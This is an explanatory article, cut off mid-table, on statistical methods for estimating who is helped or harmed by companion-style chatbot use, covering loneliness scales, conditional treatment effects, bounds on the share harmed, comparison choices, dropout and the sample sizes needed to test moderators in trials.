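# Estimating who is helped and who is harmed by companion-style AI use

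## What companion-style use is and what an average effect hides

Companion-style use is the use of an AI chatbot for company, emotional support or personal conversation. Some people use products built for this purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI, which offer characters to befriend or date. Others use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which they also use for practical tasks. Researchers have run trials to learn whether companion-style use leaves people better or worse off, and the average results are mixed. When the average effect is near zero, the chatbot may have little effect on anyone, or it may help some people and harm others in amounts that cancel out. Medicine, economics and online product testing face the same problem, and most of the statistical tools for dealing with it come from those fields.

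### How common it is

Estimates of how many people use chatbots as companions depend heavily on the question asked. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a survey conducted three months later and put the figure at 27% of internet-using adults. The pollsters counted anyone who had done at least one of seven things with a chatbot in the past six months, including amusing themselves. Of the people they counted, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is about 5% of internet-using adults and close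 to Pew's 4%.

Most companion-style use happens on general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial began. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems accounted for 68% of this use and dedicated companion apps for 5%, so a definition by product would miss most of it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses such a definition, limiting companions to systems that companies build for lasting emotional bonds and without a specific task. But people also grow attached to assistants that weren't designed for this. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 occasions on which a company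 changed or withdrew an AI that users had a relationship with, and the 19 platforms involved included ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi.

Counting messages instead of people gives a much smaller number. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone who spends one evening telling a chatbot about a divorce counts as a user in a survey about the past year but adds very little to a tally of messages.

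### What researchers measure

Loneliness is the usual outcome, and most studies measure it with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The revised form has 20 statements, which *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) reprints in full. Respondents mark how often each one applies to them, from never to often. Typical statements are "There is no one I can turn to" and "I feel part of a group of friends", which is scored in reverse. Trials of chatbots tend to use eight items; *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* lists one such selection. For telephone surveys, Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions: how often do you feel that you lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others? "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3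 to 9. In one sample, the short version correlated at .82 with the long one. Researchers who need a yes-or-no outcome pick a threshold, such as the total of 6 or more used in *Workplace and non-workplace loneliness*, a study of employees in Spain.

None of these questions specifies whose company counts, so a person who hardly ever lacks companionship because a chatbot supplies it gets the same score as a person whose home is full of people.

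That is one reason studies also measure other things. Kirk and colleagues added short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, and social connectedness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people socialised with family and friends. They also measured emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

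The outcomes do not always change together. Hughes and colleagues found that no single indicator of objective isolation, such as living arrangements or marital status, explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness among older Americans. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end but socialised slightly less. A claim that a chatbot "helped" someone therefore needs to specify the outcome.

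### Two outcomes for one person

Suppose the outcome is settled, and score it so that higher is better (for loneliness, reverse the scale). Each person i then has two potential outcomes. Yᵢ(1) is the score the person would have after a period with the chatbot, and Yᵢ(0) is the score the same person would have after the same period without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, builds three quantities from this pair:

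- The individual effect is the difference for one person: τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).
- The average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over everybody: ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].
- The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is their mean among people who share the characteristics x: τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The symbol E stands for an average over the population, and X for whatever researchers know about people beforehand, such as age or whether they live alone.

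Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, because someone who spends a month with the chatbot cannot also spend that month without it. The obvious substitutes for the missing outcome fail. One is the person's own earlier score, but people change over a month for many reasons. Fang and colleagues, who had no group without a chatbot, warn that holidays or the season could explain the fall in loneliness they saw. Another is the score of people who do not use chatbots. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led young people to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

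Random assignment lets researchers estimate the missing outcomes on average, though not for each person. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, the people with and without it will be similar on average, so the difference between the two group means estimates the ATE. The same holds within any group that researchers define before assignment, so a trial can also estimate a CATE.

The notation assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people use the chatbot, which is a little doubtful for loneliness. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and found that the users met more people in person. Presumably, some of the people they met had more company as a result.

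Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot and are scored on the three-question scale. The chatbot improves the scores of 300 people by 2 points each, as when someone goes from "often" to "hardly ever" on one question. It worsens the scores of 200 people by 3 points each, and 500 do not change. The ATE is zero because 300 × 2 − 200 × 3 = 0. Yet the individual effects are large. The standard deviation (SD) in the larger sample of Hughes and colleagues was 1.34 points, so each of the 300 improved by about 1.5 SD. A trial that reported only the ATE would not show that the chatbot strongly affected half of its users.

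Suppose next that 500 of the users live alone and 500 live with others, and that the reactions fall as follows.

| Group | Improve by 2 | Worsen by 3 | No change | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone (500) | 250 | 50 | 200 | +0.7 |
| Live with others (500) | 50 | 150 | 300 | −0.7 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0 |

The two CATEs, +0.7 and −0.7, show a difference that the overall mean did not, but only because living arrangements happen to correlate with the reactions in this invented case. If the researchers had split the same people by month of birth, they would have found an effect of about zero in every group.

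### Moderators, predictors and mediators

Living arrangement is a moderator in the table because it was in place before people began companion-style use and the effect differs with it. Much writing about "vulnerable users" concerns characteristics that are not moderators. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* (Pincus, Miles and colleagues, 2011) explains the distinctions, following earlier work by Kraemer and colleagues.

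A predictor also exists beforehand, but it shifts the outcome equally whether or not people get the treatment. Loneliness at the start is the clearest example. In the study by Fang and colleagues, it strongly predicted loneliness four weeks later, with a coefficient of 0.88. But loneliness is fairly stable (Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of .73 between scores a year apart), and lonely people who never open a chatbot will mostly be lonely next month too, so the coefficient isn't evidence that chatbots are bad for lonely people. Starting loneliness may also be a moderator. To show that, researchers would have to find that the gap between the chatbot group and the comparison group is wider or narrower among lonely people, which they can't do with a coefficient from chatbot users alone.

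A developer who restricts the chatbot for everyone with a high predicted risk of loneliness could take it away from the people it helps most.

A mediator is something that AI use changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Time with other people is a good candidate. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants who gave up AI saw more people and became less lonely, and seeing more people may have caused some of the drop in loneliness. But researchers cannot compare participants by how much they socialised during the study in the same way they would compare them by age, because the chatbot may have affected how much they socialised.

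Interpreting heavy use can lead to the same error. After adjusting for initial loneliness, Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more minutes a day with the chatbot ended up lonelier. But participants chose how long to chat each day, and a lonely week may well lead to longer chats. Minutes of use can be a warning sign, but they cannot be a moderator because they can't be measured before use begins.

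### What a perfect trial leaves open

Even an ideal trial may not reveal the share of users whom the chatbot harms, though that is a plainer number than any of these. Suppose a trial with millions of participants, no dropouts and flawless measurement finds that 30% of people are lonely in both the chatbot group and the comparison group. Those percentages don't tell us how many people the chatbot made lonely.

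With a yes-or-no outcome such as loneliness, there are only four kinds of people: those who would be lonely with or without the chatbot, those who would be lonely only with it (the harmed), those who would be lonely only without it (the helped), and those who would not be lonely either way. The first and second kinds are counted together as lonely in the chatbot group, and the first and third in the comparison group. Very different mixtures of the four kinds can therefore produce the same result, as these percentages show.

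| Mixture | Lonely either way | Harmed | Helped | Never lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one affected | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The two outcomes unrelated | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| As many affected as possible | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

In every row, 30% are lonely with the chatbot and 30% without it. More participants would make these two estimates more precise, but we still couldn't use them to tell which row is correct.

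The limits follow in a few steps. Write p₁ for the share lonely with the chatbot and p₀ for the share lonely without it. Everyone harmed is lonely with the chatbot, so the harmed cannot exceed p₁. Everyone harmed would also not have been lonely without it, so they cannot exceed 1 − p₀. In the other direction, people who are lonely either way appear in both p₁ and p₀ and drop out of the difference, which leaves p₁ − p₀ = harmed − helped. Since the helped cannot number fewer than zero, the harmed must be at least p₁ − p₀. Together:

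max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

With 30% in both groups, this gives a range from 0% to 30%, the tightest that the two percentages allow. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit these limits to Gadbury and colleagues in 2004. "Harmed" here covers only people who cross the threshold, so it excludes someone who was lonely anyway and became lonelier. Kallus extends the bounds to outcomes on any numerical scale, where the share harmed generally cannot be determined exactly either.

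Some statisticians get a single number by assuming, for instance, that a person's two outcomes are unrelated once one knows the person's characteristics. If no characteristics are known, this assumption gives the middle row, 21%. Liang and Wu object that no data could test the assumption. It also looks implausible here, since a person who is lonely without a chatbot is surely more likely than average to be lonely with one. Data from outside the trial sometimes help. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) gives a medical example in which trial data alone put the minimum probability of harm at zero, and adding non-experimental data raised that minimum to 0.21.

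Asking users does not solve the problem either. In the Elon survey, 7% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes made them feel lonely, and Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans most often say chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or relationships. These answers are useful, but respondents have not lived the same months without a chatbot, so they can only guess how they would have fared.

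Knowing more about people beforehand narrows the range. Researchers can calculate the bounds within each group of similar people and then average them, and Liang and Wu prove that dividing people more finely never widens the result. Predictors and moderators affect the bounds differently. Suppose a quarter of the participants started out lonely, and that 90% of them are lonely at the end with or without the chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall figure is still 30% with or without the chatbot. Starting loneliness is a pure predictor, because it predicts who ends up lonely but not the chatbot's average effect. The chatbot can now have harmed at most 10% of those who started out lonely and 10% of the rest, so the ceiling falls from 30% to 10% while the floor stays at zero.

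Suppose instead that the chatbot lowers loneliness from 40% to 20% among people who live alone and raises it from 20% to 40% among an equal number who live with others. Overall, loneliness is again 30% with or without the chatbot, and the upper limit on the share of users harmed is still 30%. But at least 20% of the second group must be harmed, which is at least 10% of all users, even though the average effect is zero.

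Kallus's formula calculates that floor entirely from CATEs. It averages the size of the CATE over all groups, counting a group as zero unless its CATE is negative. So searching for groups with different CATEs is also how researchers can learn the minimum harm from a trial. This is a large part of why the CATE is the practical target. A trial can estimate the CATE without assumptions about how one person's two outcomes relate, but it can't estimate the share harmed without them. The CATE also suits the decisions developers and clinicians make, because when they choose for someone new, they have only that person's known characteristics to go on.

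A group's effect is still an average. Kallus shows that if every group is given whichever option is better for it on average, trial data can never prove that this policy harms somebody, and can hardly ever prove that it harms nobody. Among the 500 invented users who live alone, the average effect was +0.7 points, so a developer would be right to leave the chatbot on for them, even though it would make 50 of them 3 points lonelier.

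## Choosing the comparison, the outcome and the time span

The invented users in the last section either had the chatbot or went without it. In a real trial, researchers must decide what going without it means. People might spend the time alone, watch videos, text a friend or talk to a different kind of chatbot, and each alternative gives a different Yᵢ(0). So the same person can do better with the chatbot than with one alternative but worse than with another. Researchers also decide what to measure, when to measure it, and whether to study people who start using a chatbot or people who stop. Several studies of chatbots and loneliness look contradictory because they differ in these choices.

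### What people do instead

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, alone and without any device. Participants answered the three loneliness questions just before and after, this time on a 100-point scale.

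| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change | Jessie's change minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

Jessie lowered loneliness by almost 12 points, or about 0.4 SD, compared with doing nothing. The difference was under 4 points compared with YouTube and essentially zero compared with a person. These differences are rough, because the groups were small and started at different levels, and De Freitas and colleagues tested each group's change against zero, not against the other groups' changes. Still, much of the large difference in the bottom row comes from the people who did nothing, who became lonelier by 5 points. Few people would otherwise spend a quarter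 of an hour sitting still without a phone.

A developer usually wants to compare a model with the same model behaving differently. De Freitas and colleagues also tested this, with 1,381 people and three versions of GPT-4. After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It rose by 0.5 points with a version that would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The 6.6-point difference between the companion and the assistant is the relevant one for deciding how a model should talk to people who come to it for company, though it covers only the first 15 minutes.

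*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, by Li, Folk and colleagues, covers a longer period and reports a different result for contact with people. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

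*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the students', so a lack of warmth does not explain Sam's worse result. The researchers suspect that the students benefited from giving support as well as getting it, and a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. A third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end.

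So a chatbot matched a person in one experiment and fell well short of one in the other. I doubt

 that the results conflict, because "a person" meant an anonymous online worker for 15 minutes in the first and a potential friend on the same campus in the second. Petrova notes that the student pairs also met briefly face to face before they began texting, and De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both details favoured the human side.

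The students had plenty of other company and were not very lonely to begin with. In *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the University of British Columbia's account of the trial, senior author Elizabeth Dunn suggests that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The benefit could differ between these groups solely because of what each would have done without the chatbot. Suppose an evening with a chatbot leaves everybody with a score of 5 on the three-question loneliness scale. It makes people who would have seen friends and scored 4 a point lonelier, and people who would have sat alone and scored 6 a point less lonely.

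### Which outcome, and how soon

In Li's trial, too, whether the chatbot Sam appears helpful depends on the outcome measured. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of these better moods did not lead to less loneliness.

The timing of the questions matters just as much in a week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues. In the chatbot group, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to an improved version of Jessie that remembered past conversations. They rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The 362 people in the comparison group only rated their loneliness, once a day. Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. The after-chat scores were also lower than the comparison group's, significantly so on four of the seven days.

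But that comparison uses ratings from the minutes after a chat. Comparing the chatbot group's *before*-chat scores with the scores of people who had no chatbot would show whether the relief lasted until the next day. On days 2, 3 and 5, the comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1. The chatbot group's before-chat average was 36.6, so by the next session they seem to have been about as lonely as people who had never talked to Jessie. Their loneliness drifted down over the week, but so did the comparison group's, perhaps because answering a daily survey about one's feelings is a little comforting.

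De Freitas and colleagues changed the paper's wording accordingly. In the abstract of the 2024 working paper, they wrote that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they wrote of "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Momentary relief is valuable, especially on a bad night, but it isn't evidence that a user will be less lonely next month. Over longer periods, the average effects look small. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health compared with a control group.

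### Starting and stopping

All of these trials gave people a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it, which answers another question.

The study recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least the past month. It randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. The one-day group served as the comparison because people asked to give up nothing may guess the study's purpose or lose interest in it.

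Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also saw more people and felt more socially supported, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. In Li's study, by contrast, mood improved and loneliness did not. Zhao and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who had also found little change in well-being over similar periods.

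An effect of 0.10 SD is small. On the three-question scale, it would be about 0.13 points, the average change if one person in seven or eight moved one answer by one step. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so this one is near the limit of what they could detect, and the true effect could easily be close to zero.

The effect also varied with account age, which the researchers recorded beforehand. Stopping lowered loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (coefficient −0.109, p = 0.02), while usual daily time with AI made no difference (0.002, p = 0.97). If the first coefficient is per SD of account age, stopping lowered loneliness by about 0.2 SD among people whose accounts were one SD older than average and had almost no effect among those whose accounts were one SD newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of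 people's routines over time. That may be right, but people chose when to open their accounts. Early adopters probably differ from later ones in age, work and social habits, any of which could explain why they responded more.

Reversing the sign of the estimate does not show that starting to use a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 SD, for several reasons.

The effect of starting is an average over people who do not yet use the chatbot, whereas the effect of stopping is an average over those who tried it and kept using it. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who were willing to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those most attached to their AI.

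Going without a companion is also different for people who have lost one than for people who never had one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes research on Replika users who reacted to the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as though their companion had died. Do and colleagues cite a study of the shutdown of Moxie, a social robot, in which users felt less loss if they had warning than if the robot stopped suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. A trial that cuts off committed users overnight would therefore measure the combined effect of grief and any benefit from having the time back.

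Stopping for two weeks also doesn't return people to where they were before they started, since friendships that lapsed during a year of heavy use may take longer to recover. On the other hand, the 14-day group reported using AI less even after the break ended, so the difference at follow-up may partly reflect lighter use in those later weeks. But logs from the 326 people who shared them did not show a significant difference in use.

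A more basic limit for companion-style use is that the trial's participants mostly used AI to get work done. 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial is good evidence that an ordinary assistant can replace some human contact, for instance when people ask it for a recipe instead of asking a relative, but it provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have nobody else.

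### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments that lasted a month. Participants chose how long to use the AI each day, so random assignment does not support the claim that heavy use makes users lonelier, though people often cite the study for it.

The researchers assigned each participant a form of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a subject of conversation. The subject was either whatever the participant liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). This made nine conditions, and 981 people finished the 28 days. Everyone was supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day but could continue as long as they wanted. Average daily time was 5.3 minutes, ranging from 1 minute for the lightest user to almost 28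 for the heaviest.

People who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Heavy users could end up lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose everyone starts with a loneliness score of 2.2 on the study's four-point scale. Half of them then have a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends or a friend moves away. Their loneliness rises to 2.5, as it would have without the chatbot, and they chat for eight minutes a day. The others stay at 2.2 and chat for three minutes. Heavy users finish 0.3 points lonelier than light users. Adjusting for starting loneliness, as the researchers did, doesn't change this gap, because the bad month began after the first survey.

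Some evidence suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use. 404 Media describes a study from Dunn's laboratory that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and questioned them every three months. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and vice versa, with effects of similar size. Dunigan Folk, a co-author, warned against calling this a spiral because other changes in people's lives could drive both.

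In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, people who chose to send Jessie more messages felt more relief after the chat. Longer chats may help more, or people may keep typing when a chat is going well. Neither this result nor Fang's shows the effect of the amount of use. To estimate that, researchers would have to randomise the amount, for example by limiting some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

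Adjusting for daily minutes causes a second, less obvious problem in Fang's study. The main analyses compare voice with text while controlling for daily time, and they found that people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text. But the type of chatbot changed how long people chatted, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen, while someone who talks to the expressive voice for that long is typical. Holding minutes equal therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. The same caution applies to the finding closest to companion-style use, that people with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Comparing the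 assigned groups without adjusting for minutes would avoid the problem.

### People who stop or disappear

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but researchers can only analyse the people who are left at the end. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, and 61% of them are missing from the results. Some left of their own accord. The researchers also excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, or who averaged fewer than ten messages a session. Someone who found the chatbot upsetting and avoided it for three days would therefore be missing from the data. If 10% of the finishers and 20% of the missing people got worse, the true rate would be 16%, but the researchers would report 10%.

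Dropout distorts a comparison more when it differs between the groups. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the chatbot group left and 14% of the comparison group, probably because taking part took 20 minutes a day in the chatbot group and under a minute and a half in the comparison group. The result held up when the researchers matched people on demographics and when they included the dropouts. But matching on demographics can't correct for people leaving because they disliked talking to the chatbot, since they may be the same age and sex as people who enjoyed it.

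Zhao and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. The last survey of the main study reached 86% of the 14-day group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus, but only 74% of the one-day group, whose bonus was $5.71. Two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 people (71%) answered. The researchers' main model assumes that people who left would have fared like people who stayed and had given similar answers up to then, which the data cannot confirm. A second method, which gives more weight to people who resemble those who left, produced similar estimates at the end of the intervention. This gives some reassurance about the 0.10 SD estimate, but less about the 0.16 SD at follow-up.

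Researchers can create the same problem by choosing whom to analyse. De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that Jessie was human and kept only the 37% who believed it. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points in that group, more than in any other. But people who take a chatbot for a person may be more trusting, or may have had a better conversation, so the belief may not have caused the larger drop.

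People who stop using the chatbot have missing data only if they also stop answering surveys. Researchers who keep surveying them can estimate either what happens to everyone who is offered the chatbot, including those who give it up, or what would happen if everyone kept using it. The US drug regulator, the FDA, recommends that researchers make this choice when they define the effect they want to estimate, and it lists stopping the assigned treatment and adding or switching to another one among the events to plan for. The first estimate is usually more useful for a product that people can stop using at any time. Zhao and colleagues could make this estimate because they kept participants in their assigned groups even if they broke the rules. De Freitas and colleagues were less able to do so because anyone who missed a day of their week-long trial received no invitation for the next day.

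### How large a change counts as harm

An average can be meaningful when the change in any one person is not. Scores on a questionnaire wobble from one sitting to the next, so some people will look worse after a month even if nothing has happened to them. The usual tool for one person is the reliable change index. With r for the reliability of the scale (1 if repeated measurements would agree perfectly), the smallest change that counts is:

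1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − r). The formula includes a 2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. The factor 1.96 sets the threshold so that about 5% of people who have not really changed will pass it, half of them in the direction of harm. Among 1,000 unaffected users, about 25 would therefore appear to have reliably worsened.

Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2023), in *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, applied the index to an online therapy programme for lonely adults. They used a nine-item version of the UCLA scale, scored from 9 to 36, and assumed a reliability of 0.90. To count as a reliable change, a person's score had to move by 2.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the groups compared, or about 0.88 SD. That is almost nine times the average effect in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Researchers can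 detect an average shift of 0.1 SD across hundreds of people, but two questionnaires are not enough to recognise a shift of that size in one user.

Whether a change is large enough to detect is also a separate question from whether it is large enough to matter to anyone. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) argue in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* that researchers have often confused the two. To find the smallest important change, they prefer methods that tie scores to an outside standard. For loneliness, researchers might ask people whether they feel more alone than a month ago, and measure how much loneliness scores changed among those who answered "a little".

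The threshold for harm strongly affects how many people seem to have been harmed. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 trials of online therapy for depression without a therapist, with 3,805 participants in total.

| Definition of getting worse | Online therapy | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable deterioration | 5.8% | 9.1% |
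| Any increase of a point or more | 26.2% | 35.3% |

Fewer people got worse with the programme than without it, so on average it prevented deterioration. The therapy column alone doesn't show how many users the programme harmed, because some of those who got worse might have done so anyway. The limits from the previous section put the share harmed between zero and 5.8% (one in 17) if harm means reliable deterioration, and between zero and 26.2% (about one in four) if it means any worsening.

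### Stating the question

"Do chatbots help lonely students?" is too vague to answer. Li's trial tested a more specific question, roughly whether texting a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks lowers first-semester students' scores on the UCLA scale on day 15, compared with writing one journal sentence a day. To make the vague question this specific, a researcher has to settle the following.

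- Who are the people, and are they starting to use a chatbot, carrying on or stopping?
- Which chatbot do they use, for what kind of conversation, and who decides how much?
- What do people in the comparison condition do with the same time?
- Which outcome matters most, and on what scale?
- When do people answer: minutes after a chat, the next day, or weeks later?
- How large a change matters, and is the scale precise enough to show it in one person or only in a group?
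- How will the analysis treat people who stop using the chatbot, and people who stop answering?

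## Testing whether the effect differs between groups named in advance

The simplest way to test whether a chatbot affects everyone the same way is to name a few groups before the trial begins, then check whether the effect differs between them. This adds only one term to a regression, but it requires far more participants than most chatbot trials have had.

### The interaction model

Researchers start by choosing a small number of possible moderators. Each should come with a reason and, ideally, a prediction of which group will do better. They measure the moderators before random assignment and, once the outcomes are in, fit this equation:

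Y = a + bT + cM + dTM

Y is the outcome, and T is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot and 0 for the comparison group. M is the moderator, for instance 1 for people who live alone and 0 for those who live with others. Putting these ones and zeros into the equation gives each group's average outcome.

| Group | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live with others (M = 0) | a | a + b | b |
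| Live alone (M = 1) | a + c | a + b + c + d | b + d |

The coefficient d, called the interaction, is the difference between the two effects. Among the 1,000 invented users in the first section, the average effect was −0.7 points for people living with others and +0.7 for people living alone, so b is −0.7 and d is +1.4. The coefficient c is how much the two groups would differ with no chatbot. A pure predictor has a large c and a d of zero.

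With the interaction in the equation, b is the effect when M is zero, not the average effect. There may be nobody with a score of zero. Scores on the three-question loneliness scale, for example, start at 3. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average score from each person's score first. Then b is the effect for a person of average loneliness, and d is how much the effect changes with each extra point.

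The 95% interval around d matters more than whether the result is significant. Intervals of −0.05 to +0.05 SD and −0.6 to +0.6 SD are both non-significant, but the first shows that the two groups respond nearly alike, while the second is compatible with the chatbot helping one group a lot and harming the other.

Even a precise d does not show that the moderator causes the difference, because the researchers randomised the chatbot, not the moderator. If remote workers fare worse with a chatbot, the reason may be their age or type of job. That matters little to a developer who only wants to predict who will fare worse, but a lot to an employer who is thinking of calling people back to the office.

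### The French trial

One of the largest trials of companion-style use took place in France in early 2026. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

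On average, people assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suspects that an AI sometimes strengthens a grievance or prolongs brooding, which makes a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

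This fits the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI became slightly less lonely. But the French participants confided in a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people who seek one out may react differently. The comparison group could also keep using AI, and the main analysis compares the groups as assigned, whether or not participants had the conversations. Both probably make the estimates smaller than the effect of the conversations. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

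In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues named five moderators: starting loneliness, how often people work remotely, gender, age, and whether they are single or in a couple. According to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they registered the trial on January 3 and the conversations began on January 26, so they can't have chosen the groups after seeing the results. Neither the paper's abstract nor Osmonbekov's article includes results for these groups, so readers can't tell from them whether the harm was evenly spread or fell mainly on, say, single people.

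The researchers did not predict which groups would fare worse. Their hypotheses concern the average effect and allow for both benefit and harm. Personal conversations might help people sort out their feelings or make them dwell on problems, and might encourage human contact or replace it. Each possibility suggests how the effect might differ between groups. If the AI replaces company, people in couples should lose more, because they already have company at dinner that it could replace. If it prompts brooding, people who start out lonely may suffer most. If such predictions were recorded in advance, the moderator results could also help decide between the explanations.

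### How many people the test needs

Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to finish, half in each condition, and calculated that they could detect an average effect of about 0.06 SD. With outcomes in SD units, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is 2/√8,000, or 0.022. For an 80% chance of a significant result (p below 0.05), the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors, or 0.063 SD. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach significance and the further 0.84 needed to reach it 80% of the time.

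Splitting the 8,000 people into two equal halves, such as men and women, gives a standard error of 2/√4,000, or 0.032, for the effect within each half. The difference between the two effects contains both errors, so its standard error is √(0.032² + 0.032²), or 0.045. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.125 SD, twice the smallest detectable average effect. More generally, if a share q of N participants belongs to one group, the standard error of the difference is 2/√(Nq(1 − q)), which grows as the groups become more unequal.

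The table gives the smallest true effect or difference, in SD, that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| People who finish | Average effect | Difference between two halves | Difference between a tenth and the rest |
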